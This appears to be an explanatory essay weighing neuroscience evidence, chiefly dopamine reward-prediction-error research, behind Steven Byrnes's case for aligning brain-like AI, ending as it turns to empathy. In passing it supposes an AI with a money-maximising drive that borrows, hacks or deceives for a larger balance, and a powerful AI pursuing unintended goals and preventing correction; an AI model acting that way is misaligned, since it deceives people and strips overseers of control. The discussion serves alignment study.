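# How far neuroscience evidence can support claims about aligning brain-like AI

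## What alignment arguments take from brain science, and how the evidence is weighed

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. Most work on it belongs to computer science, but some researchers also look to the brain. The human brain is the only known system that is generally intelligent and also, in most people most of the time, produces some concern for others. Someone who understood how it does that might be able to build the same concern into a machine. If future AI works the way brains do, facts about brains are also clues to what goals such AI will pursue and how it could go wrong.

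Brain-like AI here means AI whose learning algorithm and overall architecture resemble the brain's, whether or not it copies individual neurons. Arguments about how to align it draw on particular findings, for example that dopamine neurons carry a reward signal or that empathy comes from overlapping representations of self and other. Each finding has its own experimental literature, and some have held up better than others. The strength of an alignment argument therefore depends partly on what the experimenters measured and how far their results generalize.

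### Two subsystems and a reward function

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has developed the most detailed argument from brain science to alignment. He published it in 2022 as a series of posts on "brain-like AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do the whole range of intelligent work people do) and revised the series in January 2026. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (Byrnes, 2026), which introduces the revision, defines the technical alignment problem as building an AGI that has the motivations its programmers intended. The definition leaves open which motivations those should be, so an AGI that wanted only to design a better solar cell would be aligned if that was what its makers wanted.

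Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem learns from scratch, meaning that its outputs are useless to the animal at first and become useful only through learning within its lifetime. He estimates that it makes up more than 90% of the human brain's volume, and he includes in it the cortex (the brain's folded outer sheet), hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. The steering subsystem is the rest, chiefly the hypothalamus and the brainstem at the base of the brain. It holds mostly innate circuits, runs reflexes and supplies the signals that train the learning subsystem. The most important of these signals is reward. A reward function is the rule that determines which events are rewarding, and by how much. Byrnes argues that squirrels and people have broadly similar learning machinery, and that squirrels bury nuts while people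 pursue social status because their reward functions differ.

Adam Marblestone, who proposed in 2016 that evolution had equipped the brain with many specialised training signals, describes this picture sympathetically in the magazine Asterisk. He writes that AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have given far less attention to what signal should drive the learning. He thinks this is where they can still learn from neuroscience.

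One difficulty for this picture is that innate circuits cannot refer to concepts the animal has yet to learn. A mouse can have a hardwired response to an expanding dark shape overhead because the brainstem has its own visual system. But the genome cannot specify in advance which cortical neurons will come to represent birds, let alone debt or popularity. Marblestone gives the example of a scientist who is ashamed of making a mistake in front of another scientist whose work he admires. His shame depends on a negative reward signal from circuits that have no representation of "scientist".

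Byrnes proposes that learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors, connect thoughts to innate reactions. Each predictor starts with inputs from many neurons in the learning subsystem and learns to predict one steering signal, such as the one that produces goosebumps or the one that produces crying. Inputs that improve the prediction keep their connections, and the others weaken. After enough experience, just thinking of an admired colleague can set off an innate reaction. Marblestone says there may be hundreds or thousands of these predictors, mostly in and around the striatum. He also says that the theory is far from validated in its details, and that testing it would probably take very large brain-mapping projects.

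Byrnes argues that the source code of a brain-like AGI will have a "reward function slot", in which programmers can put anything. Some contents are probably necessary for the system to become intelligent at all, most likely curiosity, but he thinks social instincts are not. He points to high-functioning sociopaths, who can make elaborate plans and answer questions about ethics correctly without caring about the answers. This example draws partly on people he has known, so it is more an illustration than a result. Programmers could also invent drives that no animal has, such as a drive to increase a bank balance. Byrnes expects them to do so, because such drives are easy to write and would work well until the system became competent enough to borrow, hack or deceive its way to a larger balance. Nobody yet knows what to write in the slot to make the system care whether people live or die. He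 therefore recommends research into how human social instincts work and a field of "reward function design", which he added to his list of recommended programmes in the 2026 revision.

Part of this argument does not depend on neuroscience. A reinforcement learner, a system that learns by trial and error from reward, acquires no goals if its reward never varies. Byrnes gives the example of the game-playing program MuZero, which would make random moves forever if its reward were always zero. Brain evidence is needed to support the claims that people are reinforcement learners, that innate circuits supply their rewards, and that kindness also comes from those circuits. If those claims failed, designers of reinforcement learners would still have to choose a reward function, but they would lose their only worked example of one that produces decent behaviour.

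### Whether advanced AI will be brain-like

The brain-specific parts of this argument depend on the engineering premise that the AI systems that matter most will be brain-like. Today's leading systems are large language models (LLMs), which learn mainly by predicting text. Marblestone notes that their transformer architecture draws little on the brain, and Byrnes thinks LLMs are the wrong class of algorithm.

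One of Byrnes's arguments in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) is that a better algorithm than that of LLMs demonstrably exists. He describes the human cortex as a more or less uniform learning algorithm made of some 100 million repeating units. Its design has to fit in a rather small genome, and evolution had little time to alter it after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet humans invented farming, science and rockets with that one design, without further modification. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of how the cortex works but no simulation that can do what it does, so the algorithm has yet to be found. This is a good argument that another route to general intelligence exists. It does not show that LLMs will fall short, which Byrnes states as his belief in that essay but does not argue for.

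Byrnes comes closer to an argument in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*. An LLM's weights, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned, stay fixed once training ends, whereas a person's brain keeps changing. Byrnes imagines an LLM trained on text with every trace of linear algebra removed, then given a linear algebra textbook in its context window, the text the model can take in at one time. After weeks or months with the book, a human novice could solve hard problems that go beyond it, because her brain would have changed along the way. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail. He reasons that it can't understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrix multiplication, that it has a fixed number of layers in which to build one idea on another, and that it has to start making sense of the book again at every new word. He notes that nobody has run this experiment.

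Commenters on the post disputed the step about starting over. They argued that an LLM writes as it works, so what it has worked out in its last layers can return to its first layers as text, and that further training might teach it to write explanations suited to its own workings. Byrnes answered that such notes are only more textbook material. Another commenter said that ten years ago the same reasoning might have ruled out models that can do programming tasks that take an expert eight hours. Byrnes replied that someone who had read two billion lines of code could do those tasks without learning anything new. Ordinary performance data seems unlikely to settle this disagreement, since he can attribute any success to the breadth of the training text, but the linear algebra test, or one like it, could.

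Meanwhile, developers may get by without solving the problem in Byrnes's sense. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that many researchers regard the lack of continual learning as a big obstacle to general-purpose AI, perhaps the biggest. It attributes this lack to AI having no equivalent of the hippocampus, which stores new memories quickly without overwriting old ones. The essay *When Memories Get Good* describes a workaround. A model with room for a million tokens (word fragments) might do ten tasks a day, each using half of that room and leaving 1,000 tokens of notes. It could run for 50 days before its notes filled the other half, and by then the developer may have released a better model. According to the essay, real gains in intelligence would still come only with the new release.

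The strongest evidence for LLMs is their mathematical work in the autumn of 2026. On 6 October, OpenAI announced 722 manuscripts, each solving a well-known open problem in mathematics, according to Häggström (2026) in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous of these problems, which he had found with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day. In 2025, Byrnes had used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that might defeat everyone for years and still have a simple answer.

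These results fit badly with the idea that LLMs do little more than recombine what people already know. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the proofs contain new concepts or only very long chains of old ones, which a computer check of correctness doesn't settle. The results also come from a field where a machine can grade the work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the same methods to work for anything one can definitely test, and who counts AI research as testable. Byrnes's test is instead whether an AI can, with no human help, found a company and bring it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, points out that superhuman research arrived before broad autonomy in the real world. The autumn's results should therefore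 raise anyone's estimate of how far LLMs can go, though they do not demonstrate the ability on which Byrnes based his case. On 4 December 2026, Byrnes repeated in *My AGI safety research* that the learning algorithm centred on the cortex is different from LLMs and more powerful, in a passage carried over from the previous year with minor updates.

Even if some new kind of AI is needed, the wait for it would not be long, Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a state of affairs that has lasted some number of years has an even chance of lasting as many again. Transformers are nine years old, so the rule gives an even chance of an equally large advance within nine years and a one-in-four chance within three. But a new paradigm could take many forms, and Alexander's reasoning gives no particular reason to expect a brain-like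 one.

Many AI researchers think that sufficiently large LLMs will not need continual learning or an explicit model of the world. Marblestone concedes that if they are right, Byrnes's model of the brain has little bearing on AI safety. This concession is perhaps slightly too broad. Developers also use reinforcement learning on LLMs after the initial training, and Byrnes holds that the choice of reward matters for any AGI that is a reinforcement learner. The general lesson about rewards could therefore still apply even if those researchers are right, but the anatomical details of which circuits supply the rewards and how they attach to learned concepts would lose most of their relevance.

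### What four methods can show

If brain-like AI is developed, an alignment argument based on brain science is as good as the neuroscience it uses. Neuroscientists' methods differ greatly in what they can establish.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen. When neurons in a patch of tissue become more active, extra blood flows in over the next few seconds, and the scanner detects the change as the blood-oxygen-level-dependent, or BOLD, signal. The method is safe, covers the whole brain and works in healthy volunteers, so a large share of what researchers say about human values and feelings rests on it. But it is coarse: a single measurement point, typically a cube two or three millimetres across, takes in hundreds of thousands of neurons, and two intermingled populations with different functions can look like one. A region whose BOLD signal rises during a task may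 help perform the task or may merely respond to it. Researchers sometimes infer from activity in a region that a certain mental process took place. This reasoning, called reverse inference, is reliable only when the region seldom responds to anything else.

Single-neuron recording is far more precise than brain scanning. An experimenter places a fine electrode beside a cell and records each electrical pulse it fires, to the millisecond. This can show, for example, that a cell fires in proportion to the amount of juice an animal expects, which no scanner could resolve. However, even modern probes sample only a tiny fraction of the neurons in a region. Most of the work is on monkeys and rodents, because surgeons put electrodes into human brains only for medical reasons, such as locating the source of epileptic seizures. Even when a cell's firing tracks the value of an option, the cell may play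 no part in the choice.

Lesion studies examine what an animal or a person can no longer do after damage to part of the brain. If patients with damage in one place lose an ability that patients with damage elsewhere keep, the damaged tissue was probably necessary for it. This is one of the few kinds of causal evidence that come from humans. But strokes and tumours do not follow anatomical borders, damage often cuts fibres that only pass through the area, and over months the remaining tissue may take over some of the lost functions. Doctors seldom have good measurements of a patient from before the injury, and for rare conditions the whole literature may cover only a handful of people.

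Optogenetics lets experimenters switch chosen neurons on or off with light. They insert a gene for a light-sensitive protein into one type of cell, usually with a virus, and deliver the light through an optical fibre. If a behaviour begins when the light comes on, activity in those cells is enough to trigger it. If silencing the cells stops the behaviour, the animal needed them for it, at least under those conditions. No other method here combines causal control with such precision. Its weakness is that light makes many cells fire together in a pattern that may never occur naturally. The great majority of the experiments are on mice and other animals. In people, researchers have used it mainly in the eye, to try to restore some sight.

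### How much a finding should move an opinion

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result from any of these methods supports a claim. It is the probability of seeing the result if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds of the claim before seeing the result by this ratio gives the updated odds.

In a hypothetical example, a researcher wants to know whether volunteers felt fear during a task, and before scanning puts the probability at 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. The scan shows activity in a region that past work found active in 80% of experiments that frighten people and 40% of those that do not. The ratio of these rates is 2, so the odds become 2 to 3, a probability of 40%. If the region had been active in only 5% of the experiments without fear, the ratio would have been 16, the odds 16 to 3 and the probability about 84%.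 If it had been active equally often with and without fear, the ratio would have been 1 and the probability would have stayed at 25%. The result therefore depends heavily on how often the region is active without fear, a figure that papers often leave out.

Arguments from the brain to AI also depend on several claims all being true. If four independent premises are each 80% likely, the chance that all four are true is only about 41%. This is a reason to find the weakest premise before arguing over the rest.

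*AI Safety and Reproducibility* (Sarma, Hay and Safron, 2017) considers a different design from Byrnes's, in which an AI system infers what people value by watching what they do. Such a system has to start with some guess about the structure of human values. Neuropsychology might supply a better guess, which would let the system learn from fewer examples and so make fewer harmful mistakes while already acting in the world. But large replication projects had by then found strikingly low rates of reproducibility in several fields, so the paper called for an organised effort to identify and repeat the "linchpin" findings, those whose confirmation would substantially raise confidence in a whole body of work.

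Sarma and colleagues took their first candidates for replication from research on emotion. One camp in that field traces emotions to programmes that evolution has conserved across species, while another, associated with Lisa Feldman Barrett, holds that people largely construct them through social inference. Researchers would nominate studies on an open, wiki-style site and debate them until they agreed on priorities. Sarma and colleagues modelled the proposal on the Center for Open Science, which had organised replications in psychology and cancer biology with modest resources. They recognised that replication suits only results concrete enough to repeat, and wanted workshops or special journal issues for the remaining controversies. Their short, deliberately open-ended note does not settle who would coordinate the work. It is unclear whether any group took up the proposal.

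Replication alone would not have been enough, because a result can replicate every time and still not mean what people think it means. Five questions need answers before a finding can support an argument about AI.

1. Does the finding replicate? Other laboratories should get it with new subjects, and where the analysis involves many choices, other analysts should get it from the same data.
2. Does the measurement show what researchers say it shows? This is where reverse inference does its damage, and where the likelihood ratio is most useful.
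3. Does one name pick out the same tissue across studies and species? Two papers on the "prefrontal cortex" may concern places centimetres apart, and a mouse may have no counterpart to either.
4. Is there causal evidence, and does it reach humans? Often the causal experiments are on mice and the human data are correlations, and the link between them is an assumption.
5. Would the finding change a choice an AI designer faces? A result can be solid and still leave the designer with the same reward function, architecture and training data as before.

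## Dopamine neurons and reward prediction errors

Dopamine, a chemical that certain neurons release to influence others, is the best-studied candidate for the reward signal in Byrnes's account of the brain. Many of these neurons sit in two small regions of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area (VTA) and the substantia nigra, and send long fibres to the striatum and the frontal cortex. *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine*, a 2025 review, traces the link between dopamine and learning back to a 1954 experiment in which electrical stimulation of several brain regions reinforced animals' behaviour. Researchers later found that they could disrupt this effect by blocking dopamine. It seemed to become clear what the neurons signal only in the 1990s, when neuroscientists compared their firing with an algorithm from computer science.

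### Temporal-difference learning

Rewards often arrive long after the events that predict them. Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the early 1980s, lets a learner correct its predictions without waiting until the end of each episode, so it doesn't have to remember every step. The learner compares each prediction with the one it makes a moment later and treats any difference as an error.

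What it predicts is value, the sum of the rewards still to come, with distant rewards counting for less. At each step,

error = reward + γ × next value − current value

where γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. This error is the reward prediction error. The learner multiplies it by a learning rate, also between 0 and 1, and adds the result to the current value.

Suppose a monkey hears a tone, waits, and then receives a drop of juice worth 1. For simplicity, γ is 1 and the learning rate is 0.5. All values start at zero, so the tone produces no error on the first trial. When the juice arrives, the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the value of the waiting period rises to 0.5. On the second trial, moving from the tone to the wait produces an error of 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, so the value of the tone rises to 0.25, even though no juice came with the tone. The juice is now half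 expected, so its error is only 0.5. After many trials, the tone and the wait both have values close to 1. The period before the tone keeps a value near zero because the monkey can't predict when the next tone will come.

| | Error when the tone sounds | Error when juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 |
| After long training | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| After long training, juice withheld | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |

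*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) showed that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much like the entries in this table. Before training, most of the neurons fired a short burst when the monkey got juice. After several days in which a small light signalled the juice, the burst came at the light instead of the juice. When the juice didn't come, firing dropped below its resting rate at the time the juice was due, more than a second after the light. Juice that came half a second early or late set off a burst again. Each kind of response appeared in 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons.

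Schultz and his co-authors acknowledged two weak points. Their signal was a single number, so it could convey to the rest of the brain that something had gone better than expected, but not what. An animal that learned from it alone might approach food when it was thirsty. They also had to assume that every cue starts a chain of internal time markers, so that the brain can attach a separate value to each later moment. They wrote that virtually nothing was known about how brains keep track of a stimulus over that time. Much of the later dispute goes back to these two points.

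### Replications and a causal test

Other laboratories found the same pattern in mice, rats and people, using new tasks and several ways of measuring dopamine. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) calls it probably one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience. The pattern is clearest in the neurons that run from the VTA to the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum.

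*A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* (Schultz, 2024) describes experiments that first used a monkey's choices between gambles to estimate how much it valued each extra bit of juice. Equal surpluses of juice produced larger dopamine responses where the monkey valued the extra juice more, so the neurons seem to track the juice's value to the animal rather than its physical quantity. Individual neurons also differ in how steeply they respond to good and bad surprises. This fits "distributional" versions of temporal-difference learning, in which some units learn optimistic predictions and others pessimistic ones. Together, the units represent the range of possible rewards as well as the average.

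None of these recordings could show that the bursts cause learning. *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning* (Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues, 2013) tested whether they do, using a phenomenon called blocking. If a rat already knows that a sound means sugar, and an experimenter then presents the sound together with a lamp before the sugar, the rat learns little about the lamp. The lamp is paired with the sugar every time, so pairing alone can't produce learning. Prediction errors explain this result because the rat already fully expects the sugar when it hears the sound, which leaves no error from which to learn about the lamp.

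If dopamine bursts are the error signal, an artificial burst when the sugar water arrives should undo the blocking. Steinberg and colleagues first trained rats for 14 or 15 sessions to expect sugar water during a sound. For four more days, they added a flashing lamp to the sound and used a laser to activate the rats' dopamine neurons for one second each time the sugar water arrived. The next day they presented the lamp alone. On the first trial, these rats spent more time at the sugar port than two control groups did. One control group lacked the light-sensitive protein that lets the laser activate the neurons, and the other received the laser between trials. The difference was clear on that first trial but was only a statistical trend across all three test trials.

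A second set of experiments gave firmer results. The researchers replaced the expected sugar water with plain water or nothing, which normally makes rats lose interest in the sound. Rats that received the laser when the sugar water was due kept going to the port far more than the controls did, and some of the difference remained a day later, with the laser off. Pairing the laser with one of two flavours did not change the rats' preference between them, so the laser had not simply made the sugar more attractive.

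Experimenters have also silenced dopamine neurons briefly, which imitates a negative error, according to Dudhabhate and Costa. *Higher-Order Conditioning and Dopamine*, a review, describes an experiment in which rats learned that a tone meant food and then saw a light just before the tone. Silencing dopamine neurons at the moment the light ended and the tone began made the rats respond less to the light afterwards. Temporal-difference learning predicts this result, because the light can gain value only from the error that occurs when the tone begins.

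These experiments establish that a dopamine burst at the right moment is enough to produce learning that outlasts the burst. They are less decisive about what the burst represents, both because optogenetics makes the cells fire in unnatural unison and because a signal could speed up learning without being the temporal-difference error.

### Where dopamine departs from the formula

The "dopamine neurons" of the standard account are several populations that differ in genetic profile and in where they send their fibres. The activity of many of these neurons does not resemble a prediction error. Schultz describes a very early response to any noticeable stimulus, before the response to reward, and slower changes that accompany movement, risk and general arousal. In the more complex tasks that Dudhabhate and Costa review, different neurons seem to track different things, such as the animal's movements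 or its recent rewards. Some theorists keep the prediction-error formula but propose that the brain runs several copies of it, each with its own value estimates and group of neurons. This explains the variety but makes the theory harder to refute.

Another surprise came in 2013, when researchers found that dopamine in the striatum ramps up steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, even though the prediction error should be zero. A small change to the assumptions can produce such a ramp. With γ at 0.9, the correct values for the last three steps before a reward of 1 are 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and the errors between them are zero. If the animal's estimates rise more steeply, say 0.64, 0.8 and 1, the errors ramp up from 0.08 to 0.10. But this does not explain why further learning fails to eliminate those errors. Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps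 reflect environmental timescales*, instead connect the ramps to the timescale of the animal's surroundings.

The formula is harder to reconcile with the finding that some dopamine neurons respond when one reward is replaced by a different one of equal value, because the value error is then zero. Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues argue in *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors* (2019) that groups of these neurons together carry information about what was unexpected. The signal would then contain more information than the single number that Schultz and his co-authors described in 1997.

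The strongest challenge is learning that occurs without reward. In sensory preconditioning, an animal first meets two neutral cues, such as a tone followed by a light. If the light is later paired with food, the animal also responds to the tone, so it must have learned the link between the cues while neither had any value. Dudhabhate and Costa report that dopamine contributes to this kind of learning, and they regard it as one of the findings that no adjustment to the value formula can explain. *Dopamine signaling in the nucleus accumbens core mediates latent inhibition* (2022) reports a related effect for cues that an animal has often met with no consequence. Changing the dopamine response to such a cue, before any reward was involved, could improve or impair later learning about it.

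Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022) put the cue after the reward in *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*. Such a cue acquires both an excitatory association, which brings the reward to mind, and an inhibitory one, which signals that no more is coming. Silencing VTA dopamine neurons between the reward and the cue abolished both. If a pause in dopamine only lowered a cue's value, silencing the neurons should have strengthened the inhibitory association. Seitz and colleagues concluded that dopamine errors are a general teaching signal.

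*Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* takes the same view, based on three experiments in rats. Cues that came before dopamine stimulation did not gain value of their own but became linked to whatever event followed, whether or not it was rewarding. In the blocking experiment, then, the lamp may have sent Steinberg's rats to the port because it made them expect sugar, without becoming valuable itself. On this view, dopamine still signals a prediction error, but the error trains the animal's model of which events follow which, and reward is just one kind of event in that model.

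### Learning backwards from rewards

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, proposed a more radical replacement. On the standard account an animal learns forwards, asking what will follow a cue. In their model, called ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"), it learns backwards. When something meaningful happens, such as the arrival of sugar, the animal checks its memory for what came before and whether that occurred more often than chance would explain. It then converts the backward association into a forward prediction with Bayes' rule:

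P(reward follows cue) = P(cue preceded reward) × rate of rewards ÷ rate of cues

If a tone comes before every reward but only one tone in ten is followed by a reward, the backward association is 100% and the forward prediction is 10%. In this model, dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning.

Simulations of ANCCR reproduce the classic results, including blocking, so the group looked for situations where the two theories predict different results. They measured dopamine release in the core of the nucleus accumbens, where the standard account should work best. In one test, mice with no laboratory experience received drops of sugar water at random, on average every 12 seconds. The first drops were the most surprising, so the standard account predicts that the dopamine response would start high and fall a little as the mice learned to expect sugar there. Instead, the response rose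 in every mouse, even though the mice licked eagerly from the first drop.

In another test, experimenters taught mice that sugar came three seconds after a tone, then permanently lengthened the delay to nine seconds. The mice adjusted their licking, but their dopamine response to the tone did not shrink, although a reward prediction error should be smaller when the reward is further away. Dopamine also did not dip at three seconds, when the sugar used to arrive. When the sugar no longer came, the tone still triggered dopamine well after the mice had stopped licking in response to it.

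A general defense of temporal-difference learning is that its formula updates the values of states but doesn't specify which states an animal distinguishes, and different choices give different predictions. *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025) uses this freedom to argue against ANCCR. In that study, mice received extra rewards besides those that followed a cue. When the extra rewards came without warning, the mice licked less in response to the original cue, and the dopamine response to it fell. When another cue came before the extra rewards, neither changed. Both kinds of extra reward reduce the share of rewards that follow the original cue, so under ANCCR both should have weakened the dopamine response.

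A temporal-difference model can explain the contrast if it treats the interval between trials as a separate state. Unannounced rewards raise the value of that interval, so the cue is a smaller improvement when it appears. Announced rewards instead raise the value of the cue that announces them, and the interval's value stays about as low as before.

Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, answered with experiments on forgetting. Mice learned that two tones, A and B, each brought sugar half the time. One group then heard only tone A, without sugar, until they stopped licking in response. Another group heard tone A without sugar while tone B continued to bring some. When the original arrangement returned, the mice that had heard tone A alone relearned it within a few trials. The others relearned it as slowly as they had first learned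 it, and 40% never relearned it. The backward account explains this difference by proposing that only a reward that arrives without tone A can erode the memory that tone A came before rewards. Silencing dopamine neurons just after the rewards that followed tone B preserved the memory.

Prediction-error theories usually explain fast relearning by supposing that the animal infers a new hidden context when the rewards stop and stores a separate memory for it. Jeong and colleagues therefore gave a further group the unrewarded tone A first and the rewarded tone B only in later sessions. These mice lost the memory too, although they'd had days to assign it to a separate context. This result is hard to reconcile with the hidden-context explanation, but it doesn't resolve the difficulty with announced rewards, so each side currently has a result that the other's model handles badly.

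The most striking evidence for the backward model is that animals learn more from each trial when trials are further apart. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) trained mice to expect sugar after a brief tone, with about 60 seconds between trials for some mice and about 600 for others. The short-wait mice needed 94 trials on average before they licked in anticipation, and the long-wait mice needed 8.8. Both groups therefore learned in about the same total time, roughly 94 and 88 minutes. In effect, nine out of ten trials taught the short-wait mice nothing extra. The dopamine response to the tone also took ten times as many trials to appear in the short-wait mice, 36 compared with 3.6.

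Groups with waits of 30 and 300 seconds followed the same rule, learning after 176 and 16.7 trials. The rule did not hold for a wait of an hour, where it predicted learning after 1.3 trials but the mice took 3.6. Burke and colleagues also ruled out several simpler explanations. Mice that had only six trials a day, spaced a minute apart, learned no faster per trial, even when they then spent another 55 minutes in the apparatus.

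How quickly mice learn seems to depend on the time between rewards rather than the time between tones. When only half of the tones brought sugar, mice learned after 45 rewards. Burke and colleagues had calculated that they would need 44 if learning depended on the time between rewards and 91 if it depended on the time between tones. In ANCCR, this result follows from updating only when a reward arrives. If the animal is to draw on the same stretch of past experience however often rewards come, each reward has to count for more when rewards are rare. In temporal-difference learning, the learning rate is a free setting. Burke and colleagues could bring the model closer to the data by scaling that rate to the time between rewards, but the theory gives no reason to do so.

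They also tracked when the dopamine dip in response to missing sugar appeared. On the standard account, the dip should develop together with the response to the tone, since both depend on the same learned value. In the mice, the response to the tone emerged after about 25 unrewarded trials and the dip after about 107. Versions of the theory in which the animal learns the timing of a reward separately might accommodate this delay.

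The four papers from Floeder, Jeong, Burke and their colleagues all come from Vijay Namboodiri's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco. The experiments with cues and sugar used mice, most of them with their heads held still, in very simple tasks. The spacing rule is precise enough for others to test easily, but until they do, it deserves less confidence than the original pattern of bursts and dips. Other researchers also doubt trial-based accounts of learning. *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* bases its account on how much a cue changes the rate of reward, rather than on the number of pairings.

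Some researchers are looking for positions in between. Cone, Clopath and Shouval (2024), in *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations*, dispute the old assumption that time markers exist before learning. An animal can't know in advance which cue will matter or how long the delay will be, so every possible cue would need its own long, reliable chain of markers. They propose instead that the brain learns its time markers along with the association, producing a dopamine signal that resembles a prediction error but isn't identical to one. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (2026) keeps temporal-difference learning but changes its link to behaviour, arguing that a dopamine burst also prompts the animal to respond immediately. If so, licking is an imperfect measure of learned value, and a mismatch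 between licking and the theory's predictions doesn't necessarily count against the theory.

### What the alignment argument needs from dopamine

Three claims in the argument from brains to AI rely on this research. They are that brains do reinforcement learning, that a learner's values can differ from the reward that trained them, and that a brain-like AI would have a separable reward function (Byrnes's "reward function slot").

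The dispute over the learning rule does only limited damage to the claim that dopamine acts as a training signal, because evidence can be weak on the choice of rule and still strong on the existence of the signal. ANCCR reproduces the classic bursts and dips in simulation about as well as temporal-difference learning does, so the likelihood ratio between the two is close to one. Those observations do favour both over a brain in which dopamine has nothing to do with learning from reward. Experiments like Steinberg's strengthen that contrast, because altering the dopamine signal changed learning, and the effect was still there a day later.

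The claim that "brains do reinforcement learning" is already doubtful if it means that the brain runs the temporal-difference algorithm with one value estimate and one error signal. Byrnes's argument needs only a weaker claim, that some events count as rewarding and that behaviour changes to bring about more of them. The experiments with tones and head-fixed mice are more about prediction than action, because sugar arrived whatever the animal did. Self-stimulation experiments are better evidence for the weaker claim, and their results would stand even if the learning rule were revised. Schultz reviews many experiments in which monkeys and rodents learned to press levers or choose options that excited their own dopamine neurons. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* mentions mice that kept pressing even when each burst came with a shock to the feet.

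If dopamine turns out to carry a general prediction error, it will be weaker evidence for this claim, because the signal would mainly teach the animal how the world works. Something would still have to make a rat prefer sugar to a flashing lamp, so the reward function would be elsewhere in the brain, where researchers know less about it. Learning without reward also occurs in artificial reinforcement learning. Many systems build a model of their environment and use it to choose actions, and the model can improve even when reward doesn't change.

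The formula shows that values can differ from reward, because reward is an input at each moment and value is an estimate based on past inputs. In the worked example, the tone has a value of 1 after training and still has that value on the first trial without juice. Under temporal-difference learning, each unrewarded tone lowers the estimate, so the gap closes with experience. Under ANCCR, part of the gap can persist indefinitely, because no number of unrewarded tones erases the backward memory. Replacing the standard model with ANCCR would therefore somewhat strengthen the claim that values can differ from reward.

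However, Dudhabhate and Costa cite a study in which making a particular reward less desirable immediately reduced the dopamine response to it, without new trials. Animals evidently revise some values using what they know about their current needs, so a learned value does not always reflect only past rewards.

The larger difficulty is that these experiments are far removed from the scenario people fear, in which a powerful AI pursues goals its reward never favoured. A mouse that licks for a tone after the sugar has stopped has an outdated expectation, and more experience would correct its behaviour. The feared AI would meet situations unlike those in its training, apply its learned values there in ways nobody foresaw, and perhaps prevent anyone from correcting it. Dopamine research shows that value and reward are different quantities, but not how far they will diverge in a system that can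 plan, which depends on how that system generalizes. The self-stimulating mice illustrate another danger, in which a learner pursues its training signal and neglects what the signal normally stands for. In this case value follows reward quite closely, and the problem is what triggered the reward.

Both models also support the claim about a separable reward function. In their 1997 model, Schultz and his co-authors had information about reward reach the dopamine neurons separately from the predictions, and they remarked that in engineered systems the design goals determine what counts as reward. ANCCR has no reward term in the same place, but it treats some stimuli as innately meaningful, because otherwise the animal would have no event from which to start looking backwards. Anyone who built an AI on that plan would have to decide which events were meaningful from the start, which is equivalent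 to deciding what counts as reward.

The reward function may be less separate from the rest of the system in the brain than it would be in a program. Dopamine neurons' response to juice already reflects the animal's tastes, needs and attitude to risk. If different groups of these neurons use different prediction errors, there may be several reward functions or, as Marblestone suggested, many specialised training signals. Designers who copied that arrangement would have to specify each one, and a mistake in one might be harder to notice. If dopamine also directs learning about things that bring no reward, setting the reward function would not determine everything the system learned.

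Even so, the exact learning rule could affect how a designer should correct a brain-like AI. Suppose developers find that the AI has come to value a cue it shouldn't. Under simple temporal-difference learning, they could stop rewarding the cue and wait for its value to fade. If the AI learned as ANCCR does, this would suppress the behaviour but leave the association ready to return. To remove the association, they would have to give the reward when the cue was absent. Nobody has tried this on a brain-like AI, and it's an extrapolation from experiments that gave mice sugar rewards.

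None of this research shows what a good reward function would contain. The experimenters used juice and sugar because thirsty or hungry animals reliably work to get them, and the theories take that fact as given.

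## Inferring empathy from brain activity, and training AI to represent self and other alike

Concern for others might come from a well-chosen reward function, but some researchers look for its source in how a mind represents other people. According to one family of theories, people feel empathy because someone else's experience triggers some of the same brain activity that their own would. If so, a designer might make an AI system more considerate, or at least more honest, by making its internal activity when reasoning about others resemble its activity when reasoning about itself.

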